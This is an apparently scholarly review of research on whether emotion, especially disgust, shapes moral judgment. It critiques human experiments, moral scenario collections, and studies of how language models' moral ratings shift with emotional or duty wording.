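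Disgust did not affect judgments of purity violations more than judgments of other offences. Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect than other ways of inducing disgust, with a *d* of about .50 when each study counted once, but the differences between methods were not significant in that analysis. One of the largest effects in the collection (*d* = 1.16) came from an experiment in which people drank something bitter before judging six short stories. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated this experiment in many laboratories for *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, using bitter, sweet and neutral drinks. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Every confidence interval included zero, and some effects were in the opposite direction to the original. Piazza and colleagues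 also cite a high-powered replication from 2016 in which induced disgust had no effect on moral judgments.

Sentimentalists could reply that people may ignore disgust when they can tell where it comes from, but can't attribute their revulsion at incest to their surroundings. The researchers who used the filthy desk offered this explanation when plunging an arm into a gooey substance had no effect on participants' judgments. Landy and Goodwin object that unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much, researchers can use this explanation to excuse any failure to find an effect. The bitter drink was also an obvious source of disgust, yet the original experiment found a large effect.

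The evidence for other feelings is mixed. Piazza and colleagues report that in two experiments by Cheng, Ottati and Price, disgust, fear, grief and excitement all led to harsher judgments than a neutral condition, by similar amounts. Fast music also led to harsher judgments than slow music. This suggests that arousal in general matters, although Landy and Goodwin list effects of only .04 and .07 for disgust in two experiments from the same paper. Positive feelings also differ in their effects. Amusement makes people more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, but according to Avramova and Inbar, elevation, the feeling people get from witnessing virtue, makes them less willing.

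This research is strong evidence against the claim that any passing disgust makes people condemn more. It is much weaker evidence about anger at a thief or pity for his victim, because the experimenters did not manipulate those feelings. Landy and Goodwin accept that such feelings could still drive moral judgments. They are also the feelings most likely to differ between two sets of scenarios that a researcher wants to compare.

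### People who feel strongly

People who are more easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. To a sentimentalist, this looks like evidence that disgust contributes to moral judgment.

Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, tested whether the connection is special to disgust or to morality. In their first study, 202 people judged moral violations, conventional violations and merely imprudent acts, such as eating junk food, all set in a high school. They also rated how experiences such as finding mould on leftovers would make them feel. These are the correlations between each feeling and ratings of wrongness:

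| Feeling | Moral violations | Conventional violations | Imprudent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | .30 | .32 | .31 |
| Irritated | .18 | .26 | .36 |
| Angry | .05 | .31 | .41 |
| Afraid | −.07 | .28 | .32 |

Disgust sensitivity correlated about as strongly with ratings of imprudent acts as with ratings of moral violations, although people rated the imprudent acts as much less wrong. But for the moral violations, disgust was the best predictor, and anger and fear did not predict the ratings. Mouldy leftovers are poorly suited to measuring a tendency to anger, so in another study Landy and Piazza used photographs chosen to evoke each feeling. In that study, sensitivity to disgust, anger, sadness, fear, tension and negative feeling in general each predicted condemnation of immoral acts, with correlations between .33 and .43.

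Disgust sensitivity also predicted judgments unrelated to morality. People who were more easily disgusted rated students who did foolish things as less competent (r = −.21). They also gave slightly more extreme ratings to pictures, liking unattractive faces less and landscapes more, although the result for landscapes was not statistically significant on its own. Landy and Piazza conclude that people with strong feelings make more extreme evaluations of many kinds.

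Some of these correlations may come from a habit of choosing numbers near the ends of a scale, which requires no feeling. That habit does not easily explain why anger and fear failed to predict ratings of moral violations in the first study. It also cannot explain all of the connection that Donner and colleagues found, because the strength of that connection varied with the type of disgust and the moral domain, and was greater for sexual disgust. But if strong feelings also go with harsher ratings of eating junk food, a correlation between feeling and condemnation is not evidence that feeling makes a judgment moral.

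### Does harm explain the link with disgust?

Dyadic morality instead attributes the link between disgust and condemnation to perceived harm. Schein, Ritter and Gray tested this explanation in *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* with mediation analysis, which separates the part of the link that perceived harm accounts for from the rest.

In one of their three studies, 145 people each read a statement for or against religion, such as "God does not exist", and rated their disgust, the statement's harmfulness and its immorality. One unit more disgust went with 0.72 units more condemnation. It also went with 0.42 units more perceived harm, and each unit of harm went with 1.24 units more condemnation. The path through harm was therefore

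0.42 × 1.24 = 0.52

which left 0.19, no longer significantly different from zero. In a study of opposition to gay marriage, harm accounted for a similar share of the link with disgust sensitivity. The measure of harm there was a questionnaire about whether the world is dangerous, with items such as whether chaos could erupt any day, so it did not ask what harm gay marriage does. The remaining study covered 24 disgusting acts. For the 16 that were not obvious moral offences, perceived harm accounted for 54% of the link and weirdness for another 35%.

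These figures fit the theory that disgust makes an act seem harmful, which makes it seem wrong. They are equally consistent with the theory that people see harm first, and that this causes both disgust and condemnation. Disgust would then be a by-product with no influence on either judgment, but its link with condemnation would still vanish once the researchers accounted for harm. Because both theories imply the same pattern of correlations, no analysis of these three ratings can show which is correct.

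The verdict could also come before the perception of harm. In the study of religious statements, condemnation correlated at .45 with disgust and .77 with harm. If people felt disgust, condemned the statement, and then rated its harm to fit their verdict, adjusting for harm would still reduce the standardised link between disgust and condemnation from .45 to about .21. A weaker link after adjustment therefore does not prove that the perception of harm came first, although a link that disappears completely is harder to explain this way.

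Schein, Ritter and Gray also swapped the roles of disgust and harm, and found that disgust explained little or none of the link between harm and condemnation. This counts against disgust being the more immediate cause of the verdict, but the analysis does not test whether the verdict came before both ratings. In an exploratory analysis of the religious statements, anger, like harm, accounted for most of the link between disgust and condemnation, so a researcher who had measured only anger could have concluded that the step between them was an emotion.

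The paper acknowledges that mediation analysis is not strict causal evidence. It adds that disgust and immorality are not correlated once harm is in the model, and treats this as evidence against disgust as a direct cause. But by the paper's own account, disgust may still be an indirect cause, by making the act seem harmful. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which telling people that an act had made others suffer led them to condemn it. That is better evidence that harm affects verdicts, but it does not establish whether disgust affects perceptions of harm. To test that, researchers would have to change how disgusting an act is without changing the facts about its victims. Emotion ratings in a collection of scenarios are ambiguous in the same way, because a reader may report distress that came before the verdict or followed from it.

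## Do the scenario sets behind moral tests control for emotional intensity?

A researcher needs many scenarios to vary emotional intensity and the kind of rule independently. Writing and rating hundreds of them takes a lot of work, so many researchers use a published collection. Any confound in that collection then carries over into every study that uses it, including tests of language models.

Researchers who build a scenario set can choose items so that each category has the same average emotional intensity, or they can only rate the items' intensity and leave the matching to later users.

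### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

*Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) contains 132 one-sentence scenarios based on moral foundations theory. Of these, 116 describe a violation of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (another name for purity) or liberty (freedom from coercion). In one, a runner takes a shortcut in a marathon, and in another, a coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his own. The other 16 describe acts that are unusual but not immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

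The team controlled the form of the vignettes. Each one begins with "You see", has 14 to 17 words and stays within set limits of reading difficulty. The team also tried to keep the foundations from overlapping. For instance, they set the care violations among strangers because harming a friend might also count as disloyal.

In three waves, 616 members of an online panel each read 14 to 16 vignettes, so about 30 people rated each one. They rated how wrong the act was from 0 to 4 and chose the main reason it was wrong from a list with one option per foundation. They then rated how easy the act was to understand and to imagine, how often they came across such acts, and how strong their emotional response was. The team kept a vignette if at least 60% of readers chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. Both criteria concern the kind of rule, so a vignette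 could pass however strong or weak an emotional response it drew.

Averaging the published wrongness ratings within each category gives these figures:

| Category | Vignettes | Average wrongness | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 17 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| Fairness | 17 | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| Care | 32 | 2.8 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Liberty | 17 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Authority | 17 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
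| Loyalty | 16 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Social norms | 16 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.5 |

Gray and Keeney complained that purity scenarios in earlier research were milder than harm scenarios. This set does not have that problem, since its sanctity and care violations are equally wrong on average, but its sanctity and loyalty violations do differ in severity. People judged nine of the 17 sanctity violations to be worse than every loyalty violation, so a difference in results between these two categories could easily be due to severity.

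A user can get round this by choosing violations with similar ratings. Seven loyalty violations and seven sanctity violations have ratings between 2.0 and 2.8, and the two groups average 2.4 and 2.5. But these are among the most serious loyalty violations, such as a US ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans, and among the mildest sanctity violations, such as a woman burping loudly at a food truck. The match may also be slightly worse than it looks, because each vignette had only 30 raters and some of these acts probably got an unusual rating by chance. With new raters, the two groups would tend to move back towards the averages for all loyalty and all sanctity violations.

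No selection of scenarios can match the moral violations with the social norms on wrongness, because the mildest moral violation is rated 1.4 and the worst breach of a social norm 0.5. Emotional responses differ too, averaging between 1.6 and 2.3 for the six foundations and 0.5 for the social norms. Clifford and colleagues found this unsurprising because emotional response was highly correlated with wrongness, but they still recommended the social norms as a control condition for brain scans. A difference in brain activity between moral violations and social norms would then have the same confounds as the comparison between hitting and wearing pyjamas to school.

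Matching vignettes from different foundations for emotional intensity is also difficult, because the article reports emotional responses only as averages for whole categories. It does give a wrongness rating for each vignette, so researchers can use it to choose vignettes that were rated equally wrong.

### Disgust and strangeness in the sanctity vignettes

Even if two foundations evoked equally strong feelings, the feelings could differ in kind. Clifford and colleagues included an element of physical disgust in every sanctity violation to avoid the dispute over whether "moral disgust" is the same emotion. The list of reasons readers could choose from described violations of purity as "degrading or disgusting acts". This gave readers who felt disgusted a cue to choose that option, and sanctity vignettes stayed in the set only if most readers chose it. By design, the set therefore cannot separate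 breaking a sanctity rule from doing something disgusting.

A second study provides better evidence that the foundations differ in more than severity. After excluding inattentive respondents, the team used factor analysis on the ratings of 416 people who had judged all the vignettes. This method finds groups of vignettes that the same people tend to judge harshly. A vignette's average severity does not affect the grouping, because adding a point to everyone's rating of it would leave its correlations with the others unchanged. Most of the vignettes grouped by foundation, although emotional and physical harm formed separate groups.

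Three of the 17 sanctity violations did not fit the sanctity group: urinating in a wave pool, using a stranger's toothbrush, and burping and farting at a food truck. All three are disgusting, so the group can't reflect only how easily people are disgusted. They are also fairly ordinary. The acts that did fit include having sex with a frozen chicken and eating pizza off a corpse in a morgue, and many of the others are sexual. These acts may belong together because they break a rule against impurity, but it may also be because they are strange or sexual.

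The team then recommended a shorter set of 90 vignettes, keeping only those that fitted their own group and no other. This removed the toothbrush, the wave pool and the burping, and kept the chicken and the corpse. The selection made the category cleaner but probably also stranger. Gray and Keeney's complaint about weirdness therefore applies more strongly to these vignettes than their complaint about severity. Crone and colleagues object to this kind of selection because real wrongs often violate several values at once. In their collection of photographs, the ratings of relevance to the five foundations all correlated with one another above .5.

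Later researchers sometimes cite the vignettes as a controlled set. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, for instance, accurately describes them as controlling for syntax, complexity and references to social groups. It does not list emotion among the controls. Readers who remember only that the vignettes are "controlled" may assume this includes emotional intensity, which the vignettes' makers did not claim.

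### Everyday stories about good and bad acts

Emotion has a larger place in other collections. *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes* (Knutson, Krueger and colleagues, 2010) was meant to provide standard stories based on real life. The version that the Tehran volunteers rated has ten categories, including lying, infidelity, honesty and compassion. In one story about compassion, the narrator lends money to a struggling musician.

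*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* reprints a factor analysis of the American ratings, this time of the rating scales and not of the stories. It reduced ten scales to three factors, called norm violation, intention and social affect. A scale's loading on a factor is, roughly, the correlation between the two:

| Scale | Norm violation | Intention | Social affect |
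|---|---|---|---|
| Moral appropriateness | −.956 | −.120 | −.102 |
| Emotional intensity | .024 | −.066 | .896 |
| Emotional aversion | .336 | −.258 | .762 |
| Harm to others | .803 | .009 | .473 |

If the three factors are uncorrelated, one can estimate the correlation between two scales by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. For moral appropriateness and emotional intensity, this gives

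(−.956 × .024) + (−.120 × −.066) + (−.102 × .896) ≈ −.11

Across the whole collection, a story's intensity barely predicts how wrong people find the act. The same calculation gives about −.37 for appropriateness and aversion, and .44 for harm and intensity.

A correlation near zero is less useful for separating emotion from wrongness than it looks, because the collection includes good deeds, which are also moving. In Tehran, the stories about honesty and compassion had an average intensity of 4.06 out of 7, and the stories about wrongdoing 3.68, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stories about wrongdoing were clearly more aversive (4.36 against 2.96).

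Suppose five acts have wrongness scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where a negative score means that the act is good, and intensity scores of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation between wrongness and intensity is zero across all five acts but perfect across the three that are not good. A researcher who compares two kinds of wrongdoing uses only that half of the range, so the low correlation for the whole collection does not ensure that intensity is controlled. The whole collection is useful for comparing a good act with an equally intense bad one, which can show whether a response depends on the strength of a feeling or on whether the feeling is pleasant.

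### Photographs and films

The Socio-Moral Image Database of Crone and colleagues also covers good, bad and neutral content. Images that people judged very moral or very immoral were usually relevant to at least one of the five moral foundations. Arousal, which raters scored from "calming" to "exciting", rose with relevance to each foundation, and the calm images had relatively little moral content. Makers of emotional picture sets have long had trouble finding pictures that are unpleasant but calm, and Crone and colleagues report the same kind of gap in their collection.

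With 2,941 images, even a rare combination of features may occur often enough to be useful, and Crone and colleagues published a script that searches for matched subsets. But a foundation may have as few as 21 immoral images that are more relevant to it than to any other. A researcher who starts with about that many and also needs them to be calm, serious and free of well-known visual cues such as blood may end up with very few. The team planned to add more images that are emotional but morally neutral, so that researchers could contrast emotional with moral content.

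The gap is easiest to measure in a collection of films. For *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) asked people to search YouTube for short clips of wrongdoing, which 575 Americans and Australians rated. The team dropped any clip that more than 20% of viewers considered not morally wrong, which left 69. Viewers rated the strength of their emotional response from 1 to 5, using the same question as in the vignette study, and separately rated 17 groups of feelings.

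Emotional intensity correlated with wrongness at .84, so each rating accounts for about 71% of the variance in the other. Wrongness also correlated with feeling "disgusted" (.81), anger (.79), sadness (.67) and fear (.58). The same viewers gave all the ratings, which may have inflated these correlations. But the pattern also appears in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, where people judged written stories more immoral the more disgusting, angering, saddening or frightening they found them.

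How many films would be left for someone who wanted to hold wrongness constant and vary emotion? The intensity ratings have a standard deviation of 0.52 across the films. Among films that are equally wrong, the expected standard deviation is

0.52 × √(1 − 0.844²) ≈ 0.28

To get two equally wrong films that differ by a full point of intensity, the researcher could pair one that is half a point more intense than its wrongness predicts with one that is half a point less intense. Half a point is about 1.8 of these standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, about 4% of the films, or two or three of the 69, lie that far out on each side. Those films would not necessarily be equally wrong or break the same kind of rule, and some would be that far out by chance, since each rating is an average over about 42 viewers. The collection is therefore too small for a design that crosses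 emotional intensity with the kind of rule.

Clifford and colleagues had people rate how often they came across the act in each vignette, and found few differences between the foundations. McCurrie and colleagues asked about both the commonness and the weirdness of the acts in their films. The two ratings were closely related (r = −.83). Weirdness correlated with wrongness (r = .36) and with classification as a sanctity violation (r = .33), but commonness did not correlate significantly with either. The similar frequency ratings for the vignettes therefore do not show that the foundations are equally weird.

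A Japanese collection of 390 short episodes, written for *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, includes moral violations, good deeds and, unlike the films, emotional events with no moral content. In all, 1,555 people rated the episodes for valence, arousal, the morality of the main character and relevance to five foundations. Researchers can use upsetting events in which nobody does wrong to study how people respond to distress alone, but not to test whether a violation that upsets nobody still seems wrong.

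The collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Emotion ratings | Moral ratings | Contents besides wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues: 132 sentences | Strength of response, reported by category | Wrongness of each item, foundation | Breaches of social norms |
| Knutson and colleagues: everyday stories | Intensity, aversion | Appropriateness, harm, norm violation, legality | Good deeds |
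| Crone and colleagues: 2,941 photographs | Valence, arousal | Morality, relevance to five foundations | Good and neutral images |
| McCurrie and colleagues: 69 films | Strength of response, 17 groups of feelings | Wrongness, punishment, foundation | None |
| *Different judgment frameworks*: 390 episodes | Valence, arousal | Morality, relevance to five foundations | Good deeds, emotional but neutral events |

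The scales in the second column are not interchangeable. Arousal is only one dimension of feeling, so photographs matched for arousal may still differ in the strength of feeling that the film and vignette studies measured.

### The vignettes in tests of language models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 language models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He asked each model to rate how wrong the act was on the original scale from 0 to 4, and sent each vignette in a separate request so that their order could not affect the ratings. For most models, he averaged ten answers to each vignette. For the rest, he used the probabilities that the model assigned to its three most likely answers. He then subtracted the average human rating published by Clifford and colleagues from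 each model's rating.

The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, and most gave the social norms a score close to 0. But on average the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The difference was largest for loyalty. Kirgis interpreted this pattern as a liberal slant, because American liberals tend to give more weight to care and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and sanctity. He also found that the ratings of larger and more capable models differed more from people's ratings.

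The differences in severity between the foundations allow another reading. Imagine a model that pays no attention to foundations. It agrees with people about how bad each act is, but uses more of the scale, so that mild acts get lower ratings and serious acts higher ones:

model's rating = 2.5 + 1.5 × (people's rating − 2.5)

A rating of 1.5 becomes 1.0, and a rating of 3.3 becomes 3.7. Results below 0 or above 4 count as 0 or 4. Applied to every vignette in the set, the formula gives these average differences from the human ratings:

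| Category | People's average | Imaginary model's difference | Direction that Kirgis found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.8 | +0.14 | Higher |
| Fairness | 2.8 | +0.11 | Higher |
| Liberty | 2.6 | +0.04 | Higher |
| Authority | 2.3 | −0.08 | Lower |
| Loyalty | 2.0 | −0.25 | Lower |
| Social norms | 0.2 | −0.19 | Close to 0 for most models |
| Sanctity | 2.8 | +0.15 | Lower |

The imaginary model has no politics, but it reproduces every result except the one for sanctity. It also differs most from people on loyalty, because the loyalty violations are the mildest of the moral ones. Real models might use the scale this way because ten answers from one model will often vary less than the answers of the 30 or so people behind a human average. Disagreement pulls an average towards the middle. If 20 people call an act extremely wrong and ten call it not too wrong, the average is 3.0, although nobody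 chose 3.

According to Kirgis, more capable models gave lower ratings for loyalty and authority and higher ratings for care, fairness and liberty. This could mean that they hold more liberal values, or that they distinguish more sharply between mild and serious acts.

Individual vignettes could help decide between the two. One of the mildest care violations is a girl telling a boy that his older brother is much more attractive, which people rated 1.4. Models that give extra weight to care should rate this remark more harshly than people did, while models that only stretch the scale should rate it more leniently. The ambassador who jokes about Americans is the reverse case, a loyalty violation that people rated 2.8. Since the human ratings of each vignette are public, anyone with the models' answers could run this check on all 116 moral violations.

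Severity cannot explain the result for sanctity, because people judged these violations as harshly as those of care and fairness, and the models did not. This is better evidence of a difference in values than the result for loyalty, but it is unclear what the difference is. The models may give less weight to a rule against impurity. Disgust may also affect people's ratings more than the models' ratings. Or particular vignettes may be responsible. One describes a homosexual man in a gay bar who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. People rated this at 2.6, and a model trained to avoid prejudice against gay people might well rate it lower.

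The human baseline also limits the conclusions. Clifford and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 40 from an online panel and balanced the numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, though Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative. A model that is "further from the human baseline" is further from this group, and might be nearer to or further from older Americans. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples, and regards the small number of questions and answers as the greatest threat to his findings.

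Kirgis also analysed the explanations that models gave for their ratings, and calculated an "intensity" score for each foundation. This score measures how close the words of an explanation are to a vocabulary of virtues and vices, such as "care" and "harm" or "loyalty" and "betrayal". It is unrelated to emotional intensity, so a model could score high with a flat, legalistic explanation that mentioned harm in every sentence.

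To find out whether models discount the sanctity rule or the disgust, a researcher would need sanctity violations that disgust nobody. The ones Kollareth's team used are too mild for this, because people hardly considered them immoral and a model could not condemn them much less than people did.

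## How do language models respond when only the emotional or the duty wording changes?

Scenario sets often leave it unclear whether a model responds to a rule or to the disgust that comes with breaking it. Minimal pairs, in which only a phrase differs, can help separate the two. If the act and the rule stay the same and only the emotional content changes, that content should explain any difference between the two verdicts. The reverse experiment keeps the emotional content the same and adds a word of obligation, such as "must". Language models suit this method because a model given the second version in a new conversation has no memory of the first, whereas a person would remember it.

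The method can fail if the new phrase also changes a fact that matters to the verdict. It can also fail because models do not always give the same answer twice, so the verdict might have changed even with the same wording.

### How often do verdicts change anyway?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the second problem. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They gave the posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, made various changes, and counted how often the verdict on blame changed:

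| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs of the same post) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt instead of the user's message | 22.5% |

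The last two rows come from a sample of 100 unaltered posts.

So if a researcher inserts an emotion and 7% of verdicts change, the emotion may have had no effect. Individual models differ from the averages, though. Trivial edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but its verdicts varied on only 3.9% of posts when nothing changed. How often verdicts change also depends on the scenario. Across all the changes to the posts, 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. A study of contested situations will find more reversals than a study of clear ones, even if the inserted phrase has the same influence in both.

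### Adding the narrator's emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang added emotions to 4,678 contested situations from the same Reddit forum and 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. For each text, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and inserted them with an adverb or a stock phrase, such as "Feeling joy" or "Out of anger". In one pair, a narrator cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other.

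Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The first two columns of figures give the average change in rating for the Reddit situations. The last two give the share of reversals among the claims about desert:

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Reversals, positive | Reversals, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
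| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Saim and Jiang summarise the last two columns by saying that emotion can reverse up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the models gave ratings, not binary judgments. The claims about what people deserve come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. A group counts as reversed if adding emotion changes which pair has the higher average rating, for instance if the reasonable claims fall from 5.5 to 4.0 and the unreasonable ones rise from 3.0 to 4.5. The published formula also counts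 groups in which the emotion corrected a wrong order. The 20% figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Rates of 3% or 4% could be no higher than the rate from asking the same questions twice, which the paper does not report.

The rating prompt may also have produced some of the effect. It showed all three versions together and told the model to consider how much the added emotions changed how acceptable the act was. A model that follows instructions well might give different ratings because the prompt implies that it should. Rating each version in a separate request would have avoided this.

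Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang see a gap between models and people because negative emotions did not lower people's ratings. But the raters varied a lot: with negative emotions, one rater's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. Without the second rater, the average rise shrinks from 0.25 to 0.04. Qwen-3-8B's changes are far outside the range of the four raters' changes, while GPT-5.1's are inside it for both kinds of emotion. The evidence for a gap is therefore reasonable for the most sensitive models but weak for GPT-5.1.

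### What remorse reveals about the narrator

Remorse made most models rate the act as more acceptable, even though it is an unpleasant emotion, and relief tended to lower the ratings even though it is pleasant. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, the others fitted the expected pattern better. The average change for negative emotions went from +0.15 to −0.38 in Qwen-3-30B, and from −0.24 to −0.47 in GPT-5.1. All four human raters also found the versions with remorse more acceptable.

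A plausible explanation for these exceptions is that the emotions give information about the narrator. Someone who buys a puppy from a breeder "feeling remorse" recognises the case for adopting one from a shelter. Relief may suggest that the narrator expected trouble, and joy that he doesn't care about the objection. "Out of compassion" states a motive. Motives and attitudes are morally relevant on many views, so a change of rating need not be a mistake. The change also need not be a response to emotional language as such, because "I knew this was hard on her" could convey the same facts without naming an emotion.

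The claims about what someone deserves provide a cleaner test, since a woman's anger doesn't affect whether an anniversary entitles her to dinner. Negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. The drop for reasonable claims fits the idea that models penalise negative emotion even where it is irrelevant. The difference between the two kinds of claim is harder to interpret, because unreasonable claims start with lower ratings and have less room to fall.

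The effect of self-criticism also depends on the question asked. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that remarks critical of the narrator, such as "I feel like I messed up here", moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator. This can be consistent with the result for remorse, because they asked who was at fault, whereas Saim and Jiang asked how acceptable the act was. An apology can confirm that someone was at fault and still make their conduct more acceptable. When the narrator instead denied having done anything wrong, the share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone still rose, by 1.9 percentage points.

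Saim and Jiang compared versions in which the narrator reports pleasant or unpleasant emotions. They did not compare strong emotions with mild ones, so their experiment does not measure the effect of emotional intensity. They deliberately chose strong emotions, such as anger rather than annoyance, and did not ask readers how upsetting each version was.

### Making the suffering vivid

A description of the victims is more likely to affect readers than a report of the narrator's mood. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed such descriptions in 302 dilemmas where one of the two options breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

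- an emotional one, which describes the suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams";
- a relational one, which replaces strangers with people close to the agent, such as "your family";
- a consequentialist one, which spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life.

They gave these dilemmas to 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, with three question formats, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. The effect of a variation was

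shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. On average, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect, followed by the emotional, then the relational. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person read only one version of a dilemma, so nobody could compare versions. Their answers shifted by 12.2 points in response to the relational variation, 10.5 to the emotional one and 8.3 to the consequentialist one. Vivid suffering therefore changed people's answers about as much as it changed a typical model's. This does not conflict with the answers of Saim and Jiang's four raters, because a narrator's fear may not be a reason for any choice, unlike a hostage's terror,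 which is a reason to rescue her.

The hostage's terror also makes the emotional variation hard to interpret. The same number of people live or die, but the screams imply more suffering. A model that considered only suffering and ignored emotional language would also become more likely to choose killing the gang's leader. The relational variation has a similar problem, since many people think they owe more to their own family than to strangers.

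All three variations also favour breaking the rule, and none describes, for example, the fear of the gang's leader. If a vivid account of his fear made models less willing to kill him, emotional detail would seem to favour whomever it describes. If it made them more willing, almost any extra text might push models towards breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the 5 to 15 points may be unrelated to suffering, family or consequences.

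### Emotion from an unrelated story

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested irrelevant additions directly, in a counterpart to the experiments on incidental disgust. They chose 30 short texts and 30 images that people had rated for valence, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. A positive text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and a negative one a bad smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

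The texts came before two kinds of moral question, one about what to do in a short scenario and the other about who was at fault in a Reddit post. The main models were Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. In the short scenarios, negative texts generally made models less likely to choose the option that followed a moral rule. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, over 30% in scenarios with a clearly better option.

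The neutral and positive texts each also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate of rule-following by over 20%. So roughly two-thirds of the drop with negative texts may come from putting any unrelated story before the scenario, and only the rest from the story's unpleasantness. A researcher who compared the negative texts only with no text would have attributed the whole drop to emotion.

Part of the remainder may not be a change in moral judgment either. The question in the scenarios was what "you" would do, and Shaw and colleagues had rewritten the stories so that they also happened to "you". In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that a roommate who did not care about cleanliness might have put the user in a bad mood. The model was apparently predicting how an irritated person would act rather than judging what is right.

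The Reddit posts avoid this problem because the model judges someone else. Negative texts raised the share of verdicts that everyone was at fault, by 9.5% in Llama-3.2-3B, but the effects were less consistent than in the short scenarios. Verdicts varied significantly with the type of text in the three small models but not in GPT-4.1 (p = .31). When Shaw and colleagues turned on extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, the drop in rule-following in the clear scenarios became small and non-significant.

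All the stories were mild, and Shaw and colleagues did not vary their intensity.

### Adding "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, changed the duty wording instead. They took two sets of about 445 sentences and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". One set described people acting in a role that suggests a duty, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. The other described everyday acts with no obvious duty, such as putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake. They then asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models said yes this often:

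| Model | Everyday, plain | Everyday, with duty word | Role, plain | Role, with duty word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect on the everyday sentences (86%) and "have to" the weakest (64%). Negative forms such as "must not" worked about as well as positive ones.

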